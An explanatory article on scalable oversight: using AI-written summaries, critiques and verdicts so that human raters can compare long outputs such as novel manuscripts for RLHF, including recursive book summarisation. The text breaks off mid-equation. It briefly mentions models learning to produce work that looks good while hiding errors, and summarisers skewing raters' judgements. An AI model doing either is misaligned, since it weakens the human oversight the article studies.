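# Using AI Summaries to Help People Compare Long or Complex Outputs

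## Why long texts are hard to compare and how AI can help

Companies train AI systems partly on human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Researchers also use these comparisons to rank finished systems. The method suits answers of a paragraph or two, but few people can read two book manuscripts, research reports or work logs of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) in full before choosing. One remedy is to have an AI model summarize both outputs and let the person choose between the summaries. This takes minutes instead of days, but the person may not pick the same output they would have picked after reading the originals.

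### How a choice trains a model

A preference comparison starts with a prompt and two outputs from the author model, the model whose work is being judged. A rater, who is anyone a developer pays or asks to judge outputs, chooses the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes the resulting dataset as a list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

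Psychologists have known since the 1920s that people compare two things more reliably than they score one, which is a reason to ask for a choice rather than a mark out of ten. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers, who judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. The researchers had produced each piece at one of three deliberately different levels of quality. When pooled for each task, the lawyers' pairwise choices came close to the intended order (an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match). Their scores against a detailed checklist barely matched that order (0.150), and scoring took more than twice as long. Single choices were much noisier, with a win rate of about 67% for the better piece, so a developer needs to collect a good number of them.

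Training needs even more feedback. Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that people cannot practically judge every output a model produces while it learns. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each output a single number, and training adjusts it until the outputs that raters chose get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the author model writes, the reward model scores the writing, and the training procedure changes the author model to make high-scoring writing more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the author model from drifting too far from where it started. The author model will tend to produce more of whatever the raters rewarded, knowingly or not.

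Most reward models rest on one assumption about how people choose:

P(A over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that the rater chooses output A over output B. The terms u(A) and u(B) are how much each output is worth to the rater, on a scale that nobody observes directly. The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers come close to 100%. The parameter β, which is zero or positive, measures how consistently the rater's choices follow the difference in worth. If the difference is 2, the rater picks the better output 88% of the time with β = 1, 62% with β = 0.25, and 50% with β = 0.

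The reward model's score r replaces the unknown u. For each pair in which the rater chose A, training tries to minimize the penalty −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31; if it scores B one point above A, the penalty is 1.31. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Choices alone also can't separate β from the scale of the scores, since doubling one and halving the other gives the same probabilities, so developers normally fix β.

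In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption behind a fixed β, that every departure from a rater's real preference is random noise of the same strength everywhere. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure.) Random errors cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias that raters share does not, and the reward model learns it as if it were part of what people want.

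A summary can harm comparisons in either way. It may blur the difference between two works, making the rater's choices more random. This acts like a lower β, and more comparisons can make up for it. Or it may make one work look better than it is. The rater then chooses quite consistently, but by a different u, and collecting more choices only reinforces the error in the reward model.

### What length does to the comparison

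Reward modelling depends on the assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. This assumption is harder to rely on for long texts. Judging a novel may still take less talent than writing one, but a language model can write 90,000 words far faster than a person can read them.

Raters skim even short texts. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what 300 participants looked at by blurring the text on screen and having them uncover it with the mouse as they read. The responses averaged under 150 words. Participants skipped little at the start of a response and more towards the end, especially in the response they later rejected, where they skipped about 22 words on average, compared with 16 in the one they chose. Many seem to have decided partway through.

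At that length the habit did no visible harm, since raters who agreed with each other had covered about as much of the text as raters who disagreed. This is only mildly reassuring, because agreement was low to begin with (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) and, as Yang and colleagues note, raters can also agree by responding to the same surface cues. A 90,000-word manuscript is more than 600 times as long as these responses, and a reader who stops partway through misses the ending. Participants also reread something in 54% of trials, and rereading was more common among raters who agreed. With novels, rereading one of the two texts takes another six hours.

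Memory is a separate obstacle. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *DxHF* that readers of long texts may fail to retain the content and compare all of it in their heads. Someone who has just finished the second manuscript is comparing it with their memory of the first, which they read earlier in the week. The DxHF interface breaks long answers into lists of single claims.

A hurried rater's choice may not reflect a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of behavioural research to argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are salient, and that time pressure encourages snap judgements. After a quick look at a manuscript, a rater is likely to notice mainly the opening pages, the fluency of the prose and its confident tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that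 a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that raters probably hold stable preferences where one output is clearly better, but raters can't take a difference into account if they never reached the chapter that contains it.

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by keeping texts short. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) lists earlier collections of human story ratings, with average story lengths from 79 to 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Yang and Jin say it is impractical to collect such ratings on a large scale for stories of over 100,000 tokens. For their own set of 600 novels, they gathered reviews from people who had already read the books instead of hiring raters.

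### Two manuscripts and 108 hours

Suppose an author model has written two 90,000-word manuscripts of a novel from the same brief, and a rater must say which is better. A full-reading preference is the choice the rater makes after reading both manuscripts. A summary-based preference is the choice the rater makes after reading a summary of each, say 2,500 words long, written by a second model, the summariser. At 250 words a minute, the rater would need 12 hours to read both manuscripts and 20 minutes to read both summaries.

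| | Full reading | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comparison | 180,000 | 5,000 |
| Reading time per comparison | 12 hours | 20 minutes |
| Comparisons in a budget of 108 hours | 9 | 324 |

The reading speed is realistic. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At 260 words a minute, the reading would take eleven and a half hours instead of twelve.

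The 36-fold saving is more fragile, because it counts only reading. If the rater also spends ten minutes thinking about each pair, the saving falls to about 24-fold, and someone still has to pay for making and checking the summaries. Even so, the saving is very large. At twelve hours a pair, a single full-time reader would need about nine years to read a collection the size of the one in *JudgmentBench*, which holds 1,530 pairwise choices, compared with 510 hours to read the summaries.

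Comparing long outputs already takes experts a lot of time. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts in the relevant occupation compare finished products such as documents and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour, and the design called for nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks for every model tested (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

Nine preferences based on reading full manuscripts are too few to train a reward model, and 324 based on summaries are a modest start. The summary-based preferences are useful only if they carry information about the manuscripts, not just the summaries.

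### Where the idea came from

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot easily evaluate unaided. The term goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" can also suggest merely checking many outputs.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is one of two proposals from 2018 that gave the field its basic designs. It introduced iterated amplification, in which a person starts with a question too big to answer alone. The person splits it into smaller questions, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model becomes the helper in the next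 round. One example in the paper is a question about the main risks in a hundred-page design document. The person might never read the whole document, since each smaller question can concern a smaller part of it. The experiments covered only five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of the person. Christiano and colleagues said that these experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up real work in the same way.

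Leike and colleagues applied similar reasoning to judging. They proposed recursive reward modelling, in which a model that has already learned simpler tasks from human feedback helps people evaluate the next, more capable model. The example of the two manuscripts is based on theirs. A user wants to train a model to write fantasy novels but would have to read each novel to judge it, so an assistant summarises the plot and the development of the characters, checks the spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow into larger mistakes in the model it helps to train, or whether some later check could reduce them. Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of the scheme on real books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*.

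### Four kinds of help

AI can help a rater by summarizing the outputs, pointing out their flaws, supplying evidence or giving a verdict. Developers can combine these methods, but each leaves the rater with a different task.

Condensing is the only kind of help that replaces the two manuscripts with something shorter for the rater to judge. This saves reading time, but it also creates a risk. Leike and colleagues warned that if an evaluation neglects one aspect of a task, training may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. A plot summary contains none of the manuscript's prose, so raters who see only plot summaries cannot reward good sentences, and the author model's sentences may get worse without any rater noticing.

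A critique is a model's written account of the flaws in an output. The rater still works from the full manuscript, but the critique directs their attention to parts of it. For example, it might note that a character who dies in chapter 9 is talking again in chapter 20, which the rater can check in a few minutes by turning to both chapters. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes models trained to write critiques, which are needed because a model that learns from human judgement may come to produce work that looks good but contains errors people routinely miss. However, a list of flaws is a one-sided basis for choosing between two novels, since a dull book can have very few.

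An AI can give raters evidence without a conclusion. For the manuscripts, this could be the dozen passages that bear on whether the ending follows from what came before. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that can show raters search results and quotations from web pages without giving a verdict. Raters then have more work to do than if they were given a verdict, and they depend on the model to pick the right passages.

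A verdict is the model's own answer, for example that the first manuscript is better. It may come with reasons and a degree of confidence, such as 80%. A verdict saves the rater the most effort and leaves them little to do except agree. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Over-reliance means following AI help when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it, while under-reliance means ignoring the help when it is right.

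A rater who always defers to the AI adds only cost, which raises the question of why to have one. An AI judge makes the choice itself, with no person involved in the individual comparison. Yang and Jin built judges of this kind. One version receives a plot summary, a character analysis and some excerpts, much like the material a human rater might see, and returns a score for the book.

An AI judge costs less than human raters and is fairly accurate. In *GDPval*, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A capable model can also read both manuscripts in full, whereas a rater given two summaries has not. Patwardhan and colleagues still do not consider their grader a full substitute for experts, and measuring preferences requires people for a reason besides accuracy. Unlike the correctness of a date in a report,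 which of two novels people would rather have read depends on the people themselves, so an AI judge can only predict their answer. Testing that prediction requires choices from people who know the books.

When people compare texts using AI summaries, a person still makes the choice, but with less control than it appears. If one of two manuscripts gets much worse in its last hundred pages and the summariser leaves that out, the rater may in good faith prefer that manuscript only because of the omission.

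## Deciding whether a summary can carry the judgement

A pair of summaries is sufficient if the rater would make the same choice from them as from a careful reading of both originals. Even an accurate, well-written summary of a comic novel is inadequate if the rater can't tell from it that the book is funny. Crude summaries can be enough when the difference between two manuscripts is obvious, such as when one is coherent throughout and the other stops making sense after the third chapter.

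*A Methodology for Extrinsic Evaluation of Text Summarization* (Dorr, Monz and colleagues, 2005) reports an early version of this test. Ten people judged whether news stories were relevant to a given event, with 20 stories for each of three events. They judged from headlines and human-written one-line summaries before seeing the full stories. Their judgements from the summaries matched their own judgements from the full stories 81% of the time, compared with 76% for headlines, a difference small enough to be chance. Each judgement took under 5 seconds from the short versions and about 13 from the full text. The summary judgements matched labels from outside annotators only 68% of the time. Part of that shortfall arises because people disagree about what is relevant, and comparing raters with themselves removes this disagreement.

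Raters aren't fully consistent with themselves, so even a perfect summary would not reproduce every choice. A summary has to preserve which output careful readers tend to favour, and ideally how strongly. The readers have to be careful because someone who gives up on both manuscripts halfway hasn't shown which one they would prefer after reading both in full.

### Random error and systematic error

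Suppose readers value a novel by adding a score out of ten for its plot to one for its prose. Manuscript A has a decent plot and excellent prose, while B has a better plot and plain prose. A plot summary conveys the plot scores but not the prose scores, so people reading the summary guess an average prose score of 6.5 for both manuscripts.

| | Plot | Prose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, read in full | 6 | 8 | 14 |
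| B, read in full | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| A, from a plot summary | 6 | 6.5 (guess) | 12.5 |
| B, from a plot summary | 8 | 6.5 (guess) | 14.5 |

Full readers favour A by one point. With β = 1 in the choice formula, one full reader picks A 73% of the time, and a majority of nine independent readers picks A 93% of the time, because the vote removes most of the random errors. Readers of the plot summaries favour B by two points. One of them picks A 12% of the time, and a majority of nine does so only 0.2% of the time. These readers all lack the same information, so they share a systematic error towards B, which voting makes worse.

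A vague but fair summary has a different effect. Suppose it conveys both plot and prose without bias, but so vaguely that β falls to 0.25.

| What the raters read | One rater picks A | Majority of 9 picks A | Majority of 323 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both manuscripts | 73% | 93% | almost always |
| Vague but fair summaries | 56% | 65% | 99% |
| Plot summaries | 12% | 0.2% | practically never |

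At 20 minutes per pair of summaries, 323 people need about as much total reading time as nine people who each spend 12 hours on both manuscripts. For that same total time, the group reading the vague summaries picks A more reliably than the group reading the manuscripts (99% against 93%).

How much harm a slant does depends on the pair. The plot summary removes A's three-point lead in prose, which is enough to reverse its one-point lead overall. If A's plot scored 9 instead of 6, full readers would favour A by 17 to 13, and summary readers would still favour A, by 15.5 to 14.5. The same kind of summary can therefore be good enough when one manuscript is much better but fail when the two are close. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that wrong labels damage a reward model far more on close pairs than on clear-cut ones.

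A bias that affects both outputs equally doesn't distort a comparison. If the summariser makes every manuscript sound a point better than it is, the gap between any two stays the same. Something like this seems to have happened in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025), where AI models judged how relevant documents were to search queries. On one collection, GPT-4o called 56.7% of the documents irrelevant after seeing the full text and 60.6% after seeing 80-token summaries. The resulting rankings of search engines were still about as stable as rankings from full documents, presumably because the harsher labels affected all the engines equally. The smaller model Llama 3.1 8B was erratic on the same collection. It called 54% of the documents irrelevant from the full text, 30% from 80-token summaries and 63% from 120-token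 summaries, so a developer can't assume that a bias measured at one summary length will hold at another.

Giving people the same AI help can also lead them to make the same errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as factual questions and possibly unsafe actions by AI agents, and took the most common answer among three raters. On the items that the AI model got wrong, this answer was right 36.7% of the time when the raters had no aid, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% unaided, 61.7% aided) because the aided raters did better where the model was right. The aid was a list of answers, not a summary, and the study design does not establish that it caused these differences.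 Still, overall accuracy alone would not have shown that the aided raters were much less useful for catching the model's mistakes.

### What survives condensing

Summaries preserve facts better than other kinds of content. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to rate the truth of political statements on a six-level scale. Half could open full web pages as evidence, and the other half could open AI summaries of those pages. Individual ratings matched those of expert fact-checkers 31% of the time in both groups. The most common rating among five people matched 42% of the time with full pages and 38% with summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant. The people with summaries worked faster.

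This is encouraging for fact-checking, but it doesn't show that the summaries were sufficient. The two groups were different people, and they could have been equally accurate while making mistakes on different statements. Accuracy was also low in both groups, so a bad summary could not have lowered it much.

*Reading Subtext* (2024), a study of AI summaries of short stories, uses the literary theorist Gérard Genette's distinction between the story (the events), the discourse (which events the text includes, and in what order) and the narrating (the narrator's influence on style). A summary of fiction consists mostly of story. It can preserve the discourse if the summariser keeps the original order, and Yang and Jin told their summariser to do this because a non-linear structure affects how a book reads. The narrating mostly disappears, since the summariser's sentences replace the novelist's.

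Even the plot gets simpler when readers describe a novel. *An Automated Pipeline for Character and Relationship Extraction* (2020) compared readers' reviews on Goodreads with fuller plot summaries. The reviewers agreed on a core of main characters and relationships and left out many of the others, particularly in books with a large cast such as *The Hobbit*. If a summariser does the same, a novel with a rich supporting cast will look more like one without. Novels are also hard to summarise in general. In the book-summarizing experiment by Wu and colleagues, raters scored summaries of non-fiction higher than most summaries of fiction.

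Readers experience some qualities only over the time it takes to read the full text. Pacing is one, because a summariser can give two lines each to a chapter that drags for forty pages and a chapter that moves quickly. A slow build-up of dread works on a reader who has spent hours waiting for something to happen, but a rater with a summary learns what happened in the next sentence. Humour depends on wording and timing, so a retold joke is rarely funny.

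The summariser can write that the middle drags or that the dialogue is witty, but these are the summariser's opinions, and a choice based on them is partly the summariser's. An excerpt is better evidence because the rater can judge the sentences directly. But ten good paragraphs from a 90,000-word manuscript can't show whether the prose stays good, and someone, usually the summariser, has to pick them.

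### Scoring 600 novels from summaries

These losses matter more when readers care more about what is missing. The best evidence for whole books comes from Yang and Jin's dataset of 600 novels, with their average Goodreads ratings and about 340,000 reader reviews. They identified eight aspects that readers mention in the reviews, including plot, characters, writing and world-building. They then had AI models score 150 of the books, overall and on each aspect, and compared the ranking from each set of scores with the ranking from readers' overall ratings.

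The paper compared three ways for a model to evaluate a long book. In the chapter-by-chapter method, the model scores each chapter using a summary of the earlier ones, and the book's score is the average. In the running method, the model revises a single evaluation as it reads. In the summary method, the model sees only a plot summary, a character analysis and excerpts. The table gives the results for GPT-4o as Kendall correlations, where 100 means the model ranked the books in the same order as the readers' ratings and 0 means no relation.

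| Method | Plot | Characters | Writing | World-building | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter by chapter | 14.3 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| Running evaluation | 8.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Summary | 15.3 | 17.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 13.4 |

Scoring from summaries lowered the correlation only slightly overall and not at all for plot or characters. The correlation for writing fell by more than half, even though the model also had excerpts. DeepSeek-v2.5 showed the same drop for writing (7.0 to 1.8), but two of the weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8×7B, judged writing better from summaries than from chapters, so the pattern may not hold for every judge. Five rounds of scoring cost $94 with summaries, compared with $416 chapter by chapter and $499 with the running method.

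All of these correlations are low. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 13.4 means that the scores put 57% of pairs of books in the right order, and 15.2 means 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A small difference between two weak judges is weak evidence of how much information a summary loses. NovelCritique, a small model that Yang and Jin trained on reader reviews, provides better evidence. It also worked from summaries and excerpts, and its correlation was 27.7, or about 64% of pairs, well above that of any other model given the full chapters. The summaries evidently contained a good deal of information that GPT-4o had not used.

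More detail helped where the summaries were weakest. When GPT-4o received a summary of every chapter instead of one for the whole book, its correlation for writing rose from 4.5 to 8.3 and for world-building from 5.0 to 10.7. When the cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, the overall correlation fell from 13.4 to 10.1, and the correlation for writing fell slightly below zero. Yang and Jin consider this loss acceptable, but it probably isn't for a developer who cares about prose.

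Yang and Jin conclude that plot and characters influence readers' ratings most, and writing and world-building least. If so, a plot-heavy summary would be a reasonable basis for many comparisons. But readers in the dataset didn't rate the aspects separately, so the finding rests on how well models' scores for each aspect correlate with readers' ratings. A low correlation for writing could mean that readers don't care much about prose or that the models can't judge it. NovelCritique's scores for writing correlated with readers' ratings almost as well as its scores for plot (24.1 against 27.1). This makes it more plausible that the models can't judge prose, although NovelCritique was trained on whole reviews and may not separate the aspects well.

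Yang and Jin suggest a further reason, that most of the books are similar in writing quality. Drafts from an author model still in training haven't been edited as published novels have, so their prose may vary more and matter more to the choice. Other researchers do treat style as important. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) reports that studies that try to predict literary success commonly use stylistic features such as sentence length and richness of vocabulary.

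### What the choice should match

The definition of a sufficient summary takes careful full reading as the standard, and not everyone would accept that.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes a more demanding target, the answer people would give if someone pointed out their biases and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. By this standard, a judgement based on twelve hours of unaided reading is not automatically better than one based on a summary. Someone who reads the whole text can miss a contradiction between distant chapters that a summary could put in one paragraph. Some evidence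 suggests that guided reflection helps. In the studies behind *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a system that prompted people to consider other perspectives captured their own definitions of a value better than one that did not.

Unlike that system, which gave people more to think about, a summary takes information away. Someone with only a plot summary knows less than a full reader, who in turn knows less than someone in reflective equilibrium would. The argument from reflection therefore supports a summary that comes with access to the text, or one that leaves out only what the rater would disregard anyway. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also raises doubts about reflective equilibrium as a target. It quotes the economist Robert Sugden's objection that people are not perfectly rational beings trapped inside an error-prone psychological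 shell, and warns that AI help might correct a strong judge's biases but amplify a weak one's.

A different view is that the rater's preference is real, but is a preference between summaries. The raters in the example saw two plots and picked the better one. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes values, which are what people really care about, from preferences, which depend on their current understanding of the options. A rater who chooses B from the summaries may therefore still love good prose.

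This sort of mismatch is hard to notice because the raters look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The rater's answers are steady and reflect a real preference, so no consistency check will reveal that the rater is judging something other than what the developer meant to ask about. In the example, two readers of the plot summaries pick the same manuscript 79% of the time, compared with 61% for two readers of the full manuscripts. A developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would keep the misleading summaries. Roitero and colleagues found a milder version, in which people using summaries agreed with one another more than people using full pages did but were no more accurate.

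Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that there may be no stable preference to match. They draw on Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one option in a direct comparison yet rate the other higher. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference only when asked for one.

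In one dataset of ratings of AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 57% of these cases to the rater having no real opinion and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. Among all pairs of near-identical items in that dataset, about one in five showed a gap that large. In a second dataset, the less consistent raters were also more lenient about harm, and leaving them out reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

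To test the same doubt, Wu had fifty people compare pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected response in detail. This doesn't prove that they had no preference, because the texts were short and unfamiliar, the other response was no longer on the screen, and some explanations still fitted the original choice. Someone who has spent twelve hours reading two novels would probably notice a swap, though nobody seems to have tested this.

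If people do build preferences from whatever is prominent at the time, a summary helps shape those preferences. Opening with the plot rather than the characters could change which of two manuscripts someone chooses, even if neither summary contains an error. Ghafouri and colleagues still accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. The 73% preference in the example is about that strong. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) goes further towards reconciling the two positions by treating reflection as how people form preferences in new situations. On that account, every preference is built under some conditions, and a developer has to decide which conditions should count.

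Whether people can judge an output from its summary depends on what the output is for and why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may stand in for the designers and try to choose as the designers would. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative group entitled to decide how a system behaves.

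Raters of a research report are usually providing evidence about whether it is correct. Reading it in full then matters only as a way to find errors, and a summary that helps raters spot them is better than a full reading that misses them because the raters are tired. Majority voting makes sense here too if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, but the readers of the plot summaries in the example are not.

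An opinion of a novel counts only if the person has read it. Raters may also differ in taste. If they do, the 27% of full readers who pick B are not making a mistake, and the developer should record the split as well as the winner. Summaries are hardest to use when the raters serve as an authority, because a representative group that decides from material a model has selected lets that model make part of the decision.

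### A short decision list

1. Decide whether the raters are judging correctness or taste. For correctness, compare their choices with the right answer where someone knows it. For taste, compare them with the choices of people who have read the originals.
2. Write down the qualities that should decide the choice, and mark whether the rater will see each one directly, read the summariser's opinion of it, or have to guess.
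3. If an important quality would be a guess, add excerpts or more detail. If it is pacing, humour or a slow build-up, have people read in full.
4. Use summaries more freely when there is independent reason to expect a large difference, such as outputs from a strong and a weak model. A lopsided vote among summary readers is not such a reason.
5. Before paying for more summary raters, pay a few people to read some of the pairs in full. Votes on the summaries alone cannot show whether the raters' errors are random.

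## Summarising a book in stages

In 2021, it was hard for a model to summarise a book and for people to judge the summary. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Wu and colleagues built on, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (about 1,500 words), and a person could not say which of two summaries described a novel better without reading it first. Wu and colleagues got round both limits by splitting the book into pieces. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), calls the work the first large-scale experiment in scaling up alignment techniques, which are methods for getting AI systems to act as people intend.

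The experiment differs from the case of the two manuscripts in that the raters compared summaries, so the same model was both author and summariser. But the raters were in a similar position, because they had to judge writing about a book they knew only through a model's account of it.

### From 200 passages to one summary

If a text is short enough, the model summarises it directly. If it is too long, a program cuts it into chunks, preferably at chapter boundaries or other breaks, and the model summarises each chunk. The program then joins the summaries into a new, shorter text and repeats the procedure until one summary is left. The same model writes the summaries at every level.

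The table applies the typical settings to a manuscript of 90,000 words, which is about 120,000 tokens.

| Level | What the model summarises | Number of summaries | Maximum length of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | A passage of about 600 tokens | 200 | 128 tokens |
| 2 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 1 | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 3 | Up to 8 summaries from level 2 | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| 4 (top) | The summaries from level 3 | 1 | 384 tokens |

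Wu and colleagues aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten at each step, and usually by less at the top. The final summary of the manuscript has at most about 290 words, roughly one for every 300 in the original. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives figures for *Romeo and Juliet*, a shorter work from OpenAI's demonstration. The play went from 25,433 words to 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then to 7 summaries totalling 692 words, and finally to one summary of 116 words.

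A developer can use the level 2 summaries instead of the final summary. The 20 or so summaries at that level total at most 2,900 words, about as long as the 2,500-word summaries in the manuscript example, and they contain details that the final summary has no room for. Wu and colleagues found a difference when they had a separate model answer questions about books and film scripts from the summaries alone. Its answers scored 21.0 for overlap with reference answers when it used the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when it used the final summary.

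A passage from the middle of a novel can make little sense by itself, so the model also receives as many of its own earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. For example, when it summarises pages 5 and 6, it also has summaries of the pages before them. Early tests showed that this context helped. Supplying the earlier pages themselves worked less well, because the model had little room for them.

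Wu and colleagues could get noticeably different summaries of the same book just by randomly changing where the program cut the text into chunks. If a developer makes only one summary of each manuscript, part of the difference between the two summaries may come from where the cuts fell.

### What the raters judged

Training followed the method of an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Raters first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to provide training data for a reward model.

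For each comparison, a rater had the text to be summarised, the summaries of what came before it, and two candidate summaries. At the bottom level, the text was about 450 words of the novel. Raters took around two and a half minutes to read it and another minute and a half to choose between two summaries, while writing a summary took four minutes. On these bottom-level passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons also did much better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

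Raters were instructed to check whether a summary covered what was important, was accurate, and made sense without the original. At higher levels, they also considered whether it described larger developments in the story or merely listed events. They judged how well each summary used its length, so that a longer one wouldn't win just by including more.

Raters can do all of this without having read the book, because at every level they compare two short texts with a third that is short enough to read in full. Above the bottom level, that third text is a series of summaries written by the model. A rater at level 2 reads 10 to 13 of them, and a rater at the top reads summaries of summaries of summaries. Raters were told to judge only against this input and to ignore the part of the book it summarises.

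Suppose a level 1 summary of a murder mystery names the wrong killer. At level 2, a candidate summary that repeats the name counts as accurate under the instructions, and one that omits it has missed something important. A careful rater will therefore prefer the candidate with the mistake. This preference is sound given the text the rater sees but wrong about the novel, and the reward model still learns from it.

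Wu and colleagues also considered having raters judge each summary against the part of the book it covers. Raters would use the lower-level summaries as an aid and check the original when something looked contradictory or confusing. At the top level, they would judge summaries against the whole book. Wu and colleagues found this appealing and thought it might have reduced the build-up of errors, but GPT-3 could not take in enough text, and the task would have been somewhat harder for raters.

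### Forty books and the cost of reading them

To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues needed people who had read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. At about 12 hours a book, the reading alone must have taken around 960 hours.

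Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and just over 15% scored a 5. According to OpenAI, an average human summary scored about 6. Most of the model's summaries scored well below 6, and the model's summaries were on average significantly worse than the human ones. The two readers of each book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summaries were better, so people who have read the whole book can compare summaries fairly consistently.

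These results show that feedback on small pieces can train a model to write whole-book summaries that readers of the book sometimes rate highly. They don't show whether the raters' individual choices were right, because the paper reports no test in which people who had read a book repeated the comparisons that other raters had made from summaries of it.

Some versions of the model were trained with feedback on only the first level 2 summary and the 10 to 13 passages beneath it, roughly the first 5,000 words of each book. They did about as well on full books as versions trained on every level.

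Splitting the book into smaller tasks also accounts for most of the time saved. Reading a book and writing a summary took over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. In the time that Wu and colleagues spent on about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. But a judgement about one passage is less useful than a judgement about a whole book, and reading all 200 passages of a manuscript at two and a half minutes each would take over eight hours. The method saves time because raters judge only a small sample of the pieces and the model applies what it learns from them to the rest.

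The factor of 50 also holds only if each reading produces one summary. Someone who has finished a book could write several. Wu and colleagues thought this might save a lot of time, but their raters found it hard to make the summaries distinct. A reader can also compare many pairs of summaries of the same book. Readings can't be reused as much when the outputs are manuscripts, because each new output is another book to read.

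### How errors build up

Readers scored the full-book summaries well below the scores raters had given the model on any individual step. Wu and colleagues expected this, since the final summary accumulates errors from every level. Suppose each level keeps an important detail 80% of the time. After four levels, its chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, even though a rater examining any one level would be fairly satisfied.

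*ConCise* (2026), which concerns AI systems that answer questions through several rounds of document search, gives the general reason. Let Z be the details in one passage and S₁ to S₄ the successive summaries that cover it. If I(Z; S) is the amount of information that a summary S contains about Z, then

I(Z; S₁) ≥ I(Z; S₂) ≥ I(Z; S₃) ≥ I(Z; S₄)

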